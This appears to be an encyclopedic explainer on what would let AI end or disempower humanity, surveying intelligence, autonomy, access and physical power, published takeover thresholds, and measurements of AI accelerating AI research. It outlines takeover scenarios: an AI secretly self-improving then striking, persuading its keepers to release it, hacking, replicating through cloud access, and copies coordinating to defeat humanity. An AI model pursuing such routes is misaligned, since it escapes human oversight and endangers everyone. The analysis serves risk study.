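# When AI becomes able to end humanity: intelligence, autonomy and physical power

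## The properties in question, and what ending humanity means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will kill every human or permanently deprive humanity of influence over its future. People who study this risk distinguish whether an AI system would try to do this from whether it could succeed. Whether it would try depends on its goals, and in particular on whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Whether it could succeed depends on what it can do, how freely it acts, and what it can reach and move in the physical world. A system can be misaligned but too weak to do much harm, or very powerful but harmless.

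The harm an AI system can do depends on the connections and permissions people have given it, as well as on its intelligence, which gets most of the attention. As of late 2026, the best AI systems outperform professional mathematicians on some long-standing open problems. But a system like that can do little besides produce proofs if it runs on one company's computers and sends its output to one mathematician's screen. A far simpler program with authority to launch a country's nuclear missiles could start a war that killed tens of millions of people. Even that war would probably leave survivors, so "ending humanity" needs as careful a definition as the properties do.

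### Intelligence, autonomy, access and physical power

Intelligence here means how well a system solves problems, plans and learns across many kinds of task. A system at near-human level roughly matches skilled people at most work that people do through a computer, though its strengths are uneven. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, or human organisations, at nearly all intellectual work. Both levels are approximate. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that people differ so much in any one kind of mental work that no single "human level" exists, and that an AI may far exceed people in some abilities while lagging in others.

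Autonomy is the ability and permission to pursue a goal over many steps without human direction or approval. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions. Ability and permission don't always go together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that an operator may give broad permissions to a system that performs poorly on long tasks, or closely supervise a highly capable one. The ability is hard to achieve because errors compound. Aguirre calculates that a system that must get 20 steps right in a row needs about 97 per cent reliability at each step to finish the job even half the time (0.97 to the power of 20 is about 0.54). Researchers therefore often measure the ability by an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured in hours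 of a skilled person's work. For permission, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the scale that engineers use for driving automation. A system at the lowest level can act only as the person or group in charge of it dictates.

Access covers the tools, accounts, networks, money and machines that a system has or can obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research, lists access separately from criticality, which is the importance of the systems and processes an AI interacts with. One of its examples is an AI that could use its access to cloud computing to create new computing resources. That would be a step towards autonomous replication, in which an AI obtains computers and runs copies of itself on them without human help. The same model in a sealed test environment would not have that access.

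Physical power is the ability to change the material world, through machines, weapons, infrastructure or people who do as the system asks. It overlaps with access, since a networked robot arm provides both. The two are still distinct, because a system with plenty of data, money and computing may still need a person or machine to lift a box. A system can have physical power without a body of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki treat embodiment as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators.

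The same model can pose very different risks in different deployments, because its effects depend on what its operators allow and what it can technically reach, as well as on the capabilities that developers can test. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, so that it can do something a written rule forbids. Even a system with restricted access can have indirect effects. An AI with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records, but a person who trusts its summary might alter them on its advice.

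*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) bases its advice to policymakers on this separation. Nobody can yet say with confidence how capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, so it concentrates on deployment context, permissions and affordances (the actions open to a system), all of which people can change today. The weakness of this approach is that such limits do not stay fixed. Operators widen a system's role as it proves useful, and companies may face pressure to skimp on restrictions that take time or money, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

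### Two published profiles of a dangerous system

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, give significant power in today's world. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can qualify, provided that they automate the tasks almost fully.

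A system does agentic planning, in Carlsmith's sense, if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to make plans for reaching them, and carries out those plans. Thermostats and forest fires do not do this. Neither does a program that writes a business plan at a user's request, because it does not use that plan to choose its own actions.

A planning system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, the system must be able to predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it must use those same models when it plans.

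Of these properties, only advanced capability is mainly about whether an AI could succeed. Carlsmith includes the other two because his argument turns on motive: a system that plans towards goals and understands power has a reason to seek power, whatever the goals are. Planning and awareness would help such a system to succeed as well, since a bid for power against human opposition is hard to carry through without them. He also sets the bar low on purpose. Some systems that clear it might pose little threat even in large numbers, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. (His estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised in 2022 to more than 10 per cent, depends on several further premises.)

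Aguirre draws three overlapping circles: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He reads AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". The danger zone is where all three circles overlap at levels that match or exceed those of the most capable humans. He wrote in March 2025 that this combination was still unique to human beings.

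Aguirre uses the diagram to propose how the law should treat AI systems. He wants developers to be strictly liable for harm from systems in the overlap, in addition to limits on computation. The law would treat a system more lightly if it lacks one of the properties, and more lightly still if it lacks two. He acknowledges that developers who greatly increase one property tend to raise the others too. He also accepts that a system outside the overlap can be dangerous, since he thinks an AI with expert knowledge of virology should probably face tighter scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive.

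The profiles differ in how broad an AI's abilities must be. Aguirre requires competence across nearly the whole range of human mental work, while Carlsmith requires it only in some set of tasks that confer power. An AI that surpassed everyone at hacking and political strategy and planned its own actions, but was very bad at chemistry and carpentry, could meet Carlsmith's conditions but not Aguirre's.

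Neither profile names physical power as a separate property. Carlsmith says that an agentic planner need not have any particular opportunities for action, so a system that can only answer questions may count. Physical means appear much later in his report, in a list of mechanisms by which an AI might gain power, which includes automated infrastructure, human labour and destructive capacity. He includes the list partly to show that going from seeking power to holding it is not trivial. Aguirre treats "embodied intelligence", the ability to understand and act in real surroundings, as part of generality. He gives an 85 per cent chance that developers will bring it to human level by combining today's methods with other known techniques. His estimate is about skill and doesn't cover how many robots or factories a system would have available.

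According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an AI would need enough intelligence to work out a plan for overpowering humanity and enough affordances to carry it out. The paper allows that AI at the time may have had too little of either.

Leaving out physical power makes sense if intelligence reliably leads to it. An AI that beats every human at strategy, hacking and persuasion could presumably get the machines it needs by hiring people, tricking them or breaking into systems. That assumption is plausible for superintelligence but much weaker for a system near human level, which may be brilliant at intellectual work and still have no reliable way to gain access to a power station. A profile that omits physical power will make the danger from such a system look closer than it is.

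Both profiles also describe a system that acts on its own, but a person can supply what a system lacks. The makers of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, supplied the goals and plans that the program itself lacked. Sienicki and Sienicki note more generally that an AI with little autonomy can still assist a harmful user.

### What would count as ending humanity

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable human civilisation, though people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it, though people may be alive and even prosperous. An AI takeover,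 in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will, could lead to any of these.

The outcomes can overlap, and evidence for one does not establish another. Sienicki and Sienicki express the structure as a sum. Let E be the event that at least one of the three outcomes occurs, C a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q the probability of avoiding all three outcomes given that C has happened. Then:

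P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

They put no numbers into the formula, but it is useful because it distinguishes two routes. In the first, a disaster strikes and recovery fails. The second is a slow transfer of decisions that nobody can later reverse, and it involves no disaster.

Extinction would require very great destructive reach, because no one could be left alive. Human populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. An AI with goals for the period after extinction would also have to belong to a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, with their machines and industry, that could keep running and multiplying if every human died.

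Irreversible collapse requires that the survivors never rebuild, but an AI could cause it without reaching everybody. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove the collapse is permanent. In practice, permanent collapse probably requires either lasting damage to the conditions people need or an opponent that stays active and keeps destroying what the survivors build.

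Permanent disempowerment could require very little force. People and institutions might hand over one decision after another to AI systems that do the work better, each time for good reasons, until nobody has the knowledge or the organisation to take them back. Humans could keep formal authority throughout. On this route, the threshold depends on how useful, reliable and widespread the systems are, and may not involve weapons.

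The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means an advantage large enough to dominate the world completely. Its holder need not kill anyone, but must be able to prevail over every government and every rival AI. Aguirre considers how a company or country with an obedient AI could gain such an advantage through military superiority, cyberattack, persuasion or wealth. He expects the first two to lead to war and mocks the others as fantasy. Humanity could also lose its influence without any single system holding such an advantage. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which are powerless even though no one person or institution rules the world.

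The researcher Kaj Sotala added a lower level, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society without dominating it. Catastrophic here means serious harm worldwide and at least ten million deaths. A single crucial capability, such as hacking, might be enough. How much of that capability an AI would need depends on the defences it meets, so the threshold changes as those defences improve or decay. The lower level matters because an AI might act before it was strong enough to dominate, for instance if waiting would let a rival system move first. The damage could also weaken institutions and make a later, worse failure more likely.

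These thresholds do not fall in a single order. The program with authority over nuclear missiles has a major strategic advantage but no prospect of ruling anything. A world economy that runs on AI decisions might disempower humanity even if no system in it could win a war.

### Four systems compared

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile real AI systems, including the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars, on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much impact a system's actions have), goal complexity and generality. The comparison below uses intelligence, autonomy and physical power, and the system in its last row is invented.

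| System | Intelligence | Autonomy | Physical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Far above any human, at one game | Picks every move itself; does nothing outside the game | None |
| Driverless taxi | Good at one job | Drives without approval for each action; passengers choose the destination | Direct but small: one vehicle |
| AI agent, late 2026 | Near-human or better at most computer work, with uneven strengths | High on long tasks, within the permissions its operator sets | Mostly indirect, through networks and people |
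| Factory controller (hypothetical) | Modest outside production | High: orders parts, runs machines and changes output without approval | Large and direct |

More intelligence of the same kind would not make the chess engine more dangerous. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo and its chess-playing successor AlphaZero as agentic planners, but AlphaGo's models of the world cover only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. He also classes some self-driving cars as planners, but thinks they lack strategic awareness too, because they work with route maps and short-range predictions of traffic. Aguirre puts the self-driving car outside the overlap because it is autonomous but narrow. A self-driving taxi can kill a pedestrian, and a fleet under one faulty controller could kill many, but the software has no representation of what it would mean to hold power over people.

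The AI agent comes much nearer to both profiles. In March 2025, Aguirre's best candidate for expert-level general AI was OpenAI's o3 model with added tools, and he said it only "possibly" qualified, in fields such as mathematics and programming. Agents have since gone well beyond it. A late-2026 agent plans and acts on its plans, and it can explain what more computing power or a blocked shutdown would lead to about as well as an informed person can. It is harder to establish whether it uses that knowledge when it plans. Its advanced capability is uneven. It beats the best humans in parts of mathematics, but Carlsmith requires almost complete automation of tasks such as scientific research or military strategy. The agent is weakest in physical power.

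The factory controller fails Carlsmith's test because it lacks strategic awareness and Aguirre's because it lacks generality, although it can do more to the material world than the other three combined. How much harm it could do depends on what the factories make, whether suppliers keep delivering and repair crews keep coming, and whether somebody can cut the electricity.

The systems in the last two rows look more dangerous together than apart. The agent might break into the controller's network, or the factory's owner might put the agent in charge because it runs the plant better. Carlsmith notes that an AI would find automated infrastructure easier to control than infrastructure that still needs human workers. So automating a plant increases the physical power that other AI systems could gain, even if the plant's own software stays as limited as before.

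## How much intelligence would be needed

Researchers disagree about how intelligent an AI would have to be to overpower humanity. Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, focus on AI far above human level. Sotala argues that a much less intelligent AI could do it with a single crucial capability. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks intelligence brings less power than people in this debate tend to assume. The exact level would matter less if AI passed through the human range quickly. This could happen if AI systems did the research that improves AI, and by late 2026 they were doing a good deal of it.

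### AI far above human level

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers". Each means being highly skilled at a kind of task that matters in a struggle for control.

| Superpower | What it would let an AI do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve its own design, and with it all its other abilities |
| Strategising | Reach distant goals against intelligent opposition |
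| Social manipulation | Recruit human helpers, or talk its keepers into releasing it |
| Hacking | Take over computers, money and networked machines |
| Technology research | Develop weapons, surveillance systems and other tools |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and equipment |

A system that could amplify its own intelligence could use that ability to develop the other five superpowers. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, improves itself until it has all six, prepares in secret and then strikes. He is unsure whether a machine could have some of the superpowers for long without acquiring the rest. He also points out that an agent's influence over the future depends on how its abilities compare with those of agents with conflicting goals. An AI surrounded by equally capable rivals would therefore be in a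 weaker position than one far ahead of everyone else.

MIRI argues in *The Problem* (2024) that AI progress will not stop at human level, and it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. One reason it gives for expecting AI to pass human level is that the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also cites Go programs, which went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

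But Go suits machines unusually well, because its rules are exact and a program can play itself millions of times, learning the result of each game immediately. Nobody can rehearse a coup or a drug trial that way, so the speed at which Go programs overtook people is weak evidence about political strategy or biology. The engineering argument is stronger because it gives reason to doubt that human ability is a natural stopping point in any field.

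Even if MIRI is right about where AI is heading, AI could be dangerous before it reaches superintelligence. A superintelligence that outclassed every human institution at all six of Bostrom's tasks could very probably take control, but a weaker system might be able to as well.

### One crucial capability

According to Sotala, people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have whatever mental abilities a takeover requires. He argues that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were mediocre at everything else, and that people watching for superintelligence could miss it. He discusses three abilities that could do great damage (social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare) and expects that there are others. An AI would need to be ahead only on the dimensions of intelligence that matter for doing harm, which is also his reply to critics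 who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence is not a single quantity.

The intelligence required can be much lower if the AI has another kind of power. Sotala points out that anybody authorised to use a nuclear state's arsenal could start a third world war without a superhuman mind. Such a leader contributes only the decision, relying on thousands of people who built the weapons, maintain them and obey valid orders. Even a simple program with launch authority could therefore start such a war. The example leaves out how an AI would get that authority. People would have to give it the authority, or it would have to take it from them. Taking it could require exceptional skill at hacking or deception.

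An AI might also gain authority that nobody formally granted. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a company's AI only gives advice. The advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by going against it, and the AI ends up running the company. This AI would have to be very good at business strategy but could be bad at almost everything else.

Sotala calls these possibilities disjunctive, meaning that any one of them would be enough. Adding routes to the list raises the chance that at least one is real, whereas adding details to a single takeover story makes that story less likely. If three independent routes each had a 10 per cent chance of being open to some AI, the chance that at least one was open would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Real routes are not independent, since good monitoring might close several at once, so the chance would still rise with each added route,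 but more slowly.

The argument reduces the intelligence needed for mass death much more than the intelligence needed for extinction or permanent disempowerment. An AI that was brilliant at hacking and poor at everything else might shut down a country's banks and hospitals but be unable to counter the response. An AI also needs strategy, and probably persuasion, to keep power from people who want it back. Whether it would act on a temporary advantage or wait for a better one is a separate question.

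### Whether intelligence brings power

Grace, writing in 2022, thinks a common argument for the risk mistakes the source of human power. The argument is that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate humans. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in 21st-century America who can have drinks brought to him from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes almost entirely from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up over many generations.

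If Grace is right, an AI slightly cleverer than any person should not be able to produce technology slightly better than humanity's, because it would have to outperform a whole society. She notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician.

Grace also argues that money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty help people gain power, and that an AI might have none of them. Employers might prefer a slightly less able human whom they can trust. People will also have AI tools, so she thinks the right comparison is between an independent AI and a human with equally good software. Some tasks may leave little room to improve on human performance. She guesses that there is plenty of room overall, but thinks an AI might not be able to predict or manipulate people much better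 than other people already can.

She also applies the usual argument for AI risk to corporations. They pursue goals that do not match humanity's, can do things no individual could, and seek power, yet hardly anyone expects them to end the human race. Critics replied that corporations consist of people, who disagree, leak secrets and refuse orders. Copies of a single AI might not do any of these things.

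Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than humans at extracting what they need from humanity's stock of knowledge, and better at coordinating. She also says that the outcome depends on the total amount of AI thinking. AI systems that together slightly surpassed von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. Her argument is therefore strongest against the claim that one or a few systems slightly above human level could take over. It is weaker against Holden Karnofsky's argument that human-level AIs could defeat humanity by sheer numbers. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

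Events since 2022 have weakened her point about trust, because people evidently give AI work even when they doubt its reliability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed more than a billion decisions that AI agents took on its systems in August 2026 alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company did this to monitor the agents, because it does not fully trust them.

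Grace also expects AI systems to sell their intellectual work to the rest of society, so that everybody gains from it and the AI gets no private advantage. That may be true of an AI that designs advertisements, but it is much less true inside an AI company, where the work produces a more capable AI that the company can keep to itself for months.

### AI that does AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s for a process in which machines design better machines, which design even better ones. Researchers now usually call it recursive self-improvement. If it happens, near-human AI would be dangerous mainly because it would soon surpass humans.

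Suppose an AI makes an improvement of size 1, which enables it to find a further improvement of size r, then one of size r², and so on. If r is below 1, the gains shrink and add up to 1/(1 − r). When r is 0.5, for example, the total is only twice the original improvement. If r is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last, and growth continues until something else limits it, such as the supply of chips. The value of r rises as AI gets better at research and falls as the easy ideas are used up.

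In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up research greatly. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow at closer to AI's rate. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up the most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. On this view, an AI could become superhuman at theory long before it produced new machines or medicines.

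Evidence that AI can do parts of AI research accumulated quickly in 2025 and 2026. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had effectively mastered the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Both tests set the goal and the measure of success in advance, but choosing these is a large part of what researchers do.

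#### How much of the work AI does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure the share of its own research that Claude leads. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then graded each category on the research group Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude leading, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a human only supervises.

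By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the measured work but did none of it fully autonomously.

The trend is striking, but the index depends on Claude's judgement of itself, because Claude both gathered the evidence and marked it. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Claude's share of the work also doesn't show how fast the research is progressing. If Claude led a quarter of the tasks and its human colleagues spent the time saved checking its output, the research might go hardly any faster.

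#### How much faster research goes

A small team from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was progressing. It examined the company's benchmark results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's recent rate of improvement at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

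*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

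METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes the trend continues on harder and less well-defined work, which METR's data mostly do not cover. Grace had expected AI to speed up its own development gradually, as other technologies have, rather than in minutes. A doubling of pace over about a year is gradual by that standard but very fast for an industry. Nobody has measured whether r is above or below 1.

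Estimates of AI's contribution are hard to compare because some measure how much faster people work and others measure how much faster AI improves. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which does not mean they did eight times as much research. Using this figure, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026), though some of his colleagues disagree.

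The next step is to convert faster work into faster progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require speeding up labour roughly 40 times, about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times for the labour speed-up needed.

A simplified model helps explain why the estimates differ so much. Let f be the share of research time spent on human work, with the rest spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the human work s times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. At s = 5, the pace doubles if f is 62.5 per cent. At s = 40, it doubles if f is about 51 per cent. If f is 50 per cent or less, no speed-up of human work can double the pace, because the experiments take as long as before. Estimates of the speed-up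 needed can therefore differ greatly even if they assume similar waiting times. The model leaves out that researchers could also reduce the waiting by choosing experiments better and running fewer of them.

#### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can do that. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results but was not allowed to write or run any code. A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming for every participant, human or AI, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an advanced AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits. The best human attempt at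 each problem was the standard for comparison.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, its multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

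The quality of the final results, regardless of the computing used, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. Recent models were therefore getting much quicker at matching an expert's results, while their lead over the expert at the end of the full 40 hours grew more slowly.

The tasks were also better defined than most research. Participants, human or AI, did not have to decide which problems were worth working on, and models could check their progress against a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The strongest human participants measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether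 a gain was real.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. An AI grader sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty and found none with a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained none either. The human experts' final submissions had no such inventions, so the result reflects the limits of 40 hours on one chip more than a gap between humans and machines. This limits its value as evidence that AI cannot sustain its own progress.

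When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability of a runaway driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call these figures naive extrapolations because the figures rest on the assumption that judgement improves as fast in large-scale research on thousands of chips as it does in research on one.

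### Uneven abilities

AI that is good at research is not equally good at everything else, or even at all parts of research. Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic's training program run about 52 times as fast, a far larger speedup than a skilled human achieves in a working day.

A machine may have part of one of Bostrom's superpowers well before it has the rest of it. Intelligence amplification, for example, requires both writing fast code and judging which research is worth doing, and models have been much weaker at the second.

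In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic released TASTE, a test of that kind of judgement. It consists of 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research, all rated by experienced researchers. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the experts preferred. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and human researchers score an estimated 77 per cent. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, scored 60 per cent at its highest reasoning effort and 48 per cent at low effort.

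With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the best model may have done little better than guessing, and small differences between models are not meaningful. The human standard also seems unreliable, because agreement with other researchers was just 53 per cent before the experts discussed their ratings and TASTE kept only the confident ones. The models could not discuss their answers. An AI that disagrees with the experts could also be right, because TASTE scores answers by the experts' opinions, not by whether the research succeeded.

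TASTE and TasteVal both test judgement about research, and their results seem to contradict each other, probably because only TasteVal gives the model feedback. In TasteVal a model tries something, sees a score and tries again, while in TASTE it judges a plan that nobody has carried out. Planning to take power is more like TASTE, because an AI could attempt a takeover only a few times at most, and perhaps only once.

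AI models also fell short in a test of ordinary office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

These differences make it hard to mark the danger point on a single scale of intelligence. If system A scores 95 out of 100 at hacking and 25 at long-term strategy, and system B scores 60 at both, their averages are the same, but A might be able to cause a catastrophe that B could not. The danger depends on an AI's highest score among the abilities that matter if Sotala is right that one crucial capability is enough, but on its lowest if a lasting takeover requires all of them, as Bostrom's scenario suggests. An average is a poor guide to either score,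 and it can rise because a model has improved at something irrelevant to both.

Other single measures have similar gaps. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, does not capture the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Testing each dangerous ability separately instead would cover only the abilities somebody has thought to test, and Sotala expects some crucial capabilities to be still unidentified.

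## Numbers, speed and coordination

An AI that is no cleverer than a person still has one great advantage, which is that its owner can copy it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that copying could let AI defeat humanity without superintelligence. By defeat he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they would try, assumes that they coordinate against people, and asks who would win. He compares them to skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as the people on Earth and multiplying fast, who attack civilisation using only the internet. (They would have no bodies, but he expects them to recruit people and operate machines remotely.)

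### How many copies could run

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A developer that has just trained a model therefore has enough computers to run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = training computation ÷ (computation per second to run one copy × 31.5 million)

The last figure is the number of seconds in a year. Karnofsky takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy. The formula gives about 320 million copies, which he rounds to 300 million. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. He treats 300 million as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers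 and find ways to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. With the central estimate, the amount of computation used in the same training run would be enough to run 32 million copies. The calculation also assumes that the developer can pay for that much computation again after training. When a reader questioned this, Karnofsky replied that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked.

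The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Karnofsky's run of 10³⁰ operations would be 2,000 times larger. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of Karnofsky's size would come nearly five years after Grok 4's.

The computing power needed to run a copy is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token (a word or piece of a word). The first three rows below assume 300 billion and differ in how many tokens count as a person's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour.

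| Assumption about one copy | Operations per second | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses as many tokens as a person thinks | 2.5 × 10¹² | 6.3 million |
| Uses 100,000 tokens per hour of human work | 8.3 × 10¹² | 1.9 million |
| Uses 1 million tokens per hour of human work | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 190,000 |
| Karnofsky's running cost | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| Needs as much computation as one estimate for the human brain | 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |

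Every row uses Grok 4's training run, so the first three combine one company's training with another's running costs. All the rows assume that the copies work day and night and that chips are as productive when running a model as when training it. The second assumption is probably generous, because Epoch AI thinks chips that run models achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their maximum. Differences in running costs alone change the answer by a factor of 400.

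Agents can be expensive to run because they use so many tokens. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which agents used 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as models use for ordinary chat and code reasoning. But the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The best models do not necessarily become cheaper to run as a result, because developers often spend the savings on larger models and longer reasoning.

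The formula also leaves out the chips that companies buy to serve customers. Counting those, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 7 million workers on the tasks AI could already do, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) makes a similar estimate for the whole world, based on projected shipments of memory chips between 2025 and 2027. That hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or about 1.9 billion using the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agents work nights and weekends, so the 33 to 171 million would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

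The world could therefore have as many AIs as Karnofsky describes within a few years, long before any training run reaches 10³⁰ operations. But they would be spread across many owners, and the hours they run are a poor measure of how much work they get done, since even the best models fell short in Epoch AI's test of office tasks.

### Speed

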